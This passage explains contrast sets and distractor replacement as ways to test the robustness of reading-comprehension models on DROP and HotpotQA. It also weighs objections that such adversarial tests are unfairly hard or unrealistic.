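Suppose the score doesn't fall. Gardner and colleagues explain why this settles less than a fall would. They propose contrast sets, groups of test questions that experts make by editing an existing one slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. In their notation, a contrast set for an input x is a sample of inputs x′ that satisfy

d(x, x′) < ε

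where d is some measure of distance and ε is small. In practice they leave the distance to the judgement of the experts. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every version right. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, one model scored 79.9 F1 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and it got every version right in only 39% of the sets.

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets, like ordinary and adversarial test sets, have only "negative predictive power". Failing on a small edit shows that a model is not following the right rule near that question, but passing does not show that it is, because the model might fail on another edit and nobody can write them all. Bhuiya and colleagues apply the point to HotpotQA, where Llama 2 would have seemed robust if tested only with AddDoc.

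Another weakness of distractor replacement is that the right answer never changes, so a model can pass by recalling the answer from memory or by using only one paragraph, as in the Kaiser Ventures question.

A contrast set could deal with both problems. For the bonobo question, the experimenter might include a paragraph about another ape that people used to call by a different name. The Lomako paragraph would say that the reserve protects the bonobo in one version and the second ape in the other. The question and both ape paragraphs stay the same, but the right answer switches. A model that ignores the Lomako paragraph gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. A model that guesses between the apes gets both versions right a quarter of the time, so the test needs many questions or more versions of each. Invented names for the reserve and the apes would keep the model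 from answering from memory.

This takes more work than rerunning a search. For most of their datasets, Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit. At that rate, 1,000 edits would take 17 to 50 hours. Keeping two paragraphs consistent with each other would probably take longer.

### Are these tests unfairly hard?

The objection is strongest when a model helped to choose the distractors, since that model is then at a special disadvantage. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with a model left too many questions whose correct label human annotators had disagreed about. On two of their datasets, filtering with strong models put nearly all scores between 35% and 45%, close enough together that a few disputed questions can change the ranking. Selecting distractors carries a similar risk, because the paragraph that looks most like it contains an answer sometimes does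 contain one.

Another objection is that these tests are unrealistic. Someone looking up an ice hockey team's arena will rarely come across a second arena invented to mislead them, so a model that fails the test may still do well in ordinary use.

The test's design can address most of the first objection. Gardner and colleagues keep models out of the process, except for a handful of trial edits, so that the test doesn't reflect the quirks of one system. A plain re-draw of the distractors also avoids this problem and takes almost no extra work. Checking people's scores on the new version guards against disputed answers. Phang and colleagues ask researchers to keep these problems in mind when they compare models, but they don't reject adversarial tests.

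How realistic the distractors need to be depends on the test's purpose. A test meant to predict how well a model will answer real queries should use whatever paragraphs a real search returns, rather than one about an invented arena. A test of whether the model uses the link between two paragraphs can use artificial text, as long as one answer is still clearly right.

The objection does hold against treating the lower score as the model's *true* score. BERT's score on selected distractors depends on how the researchers chose them, just as its original score depends on the search HotpotQA used to find distractors. Scores on several kinds of distractor are more informative than any single score. Gardner and colleagues recommend that dataset creators build such extra tests before release, because by the time others do it, people have already drawn conclusions from the original scores. For HotpotQA,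 a second set of eight search results per question would have exposed the problem in 2018.
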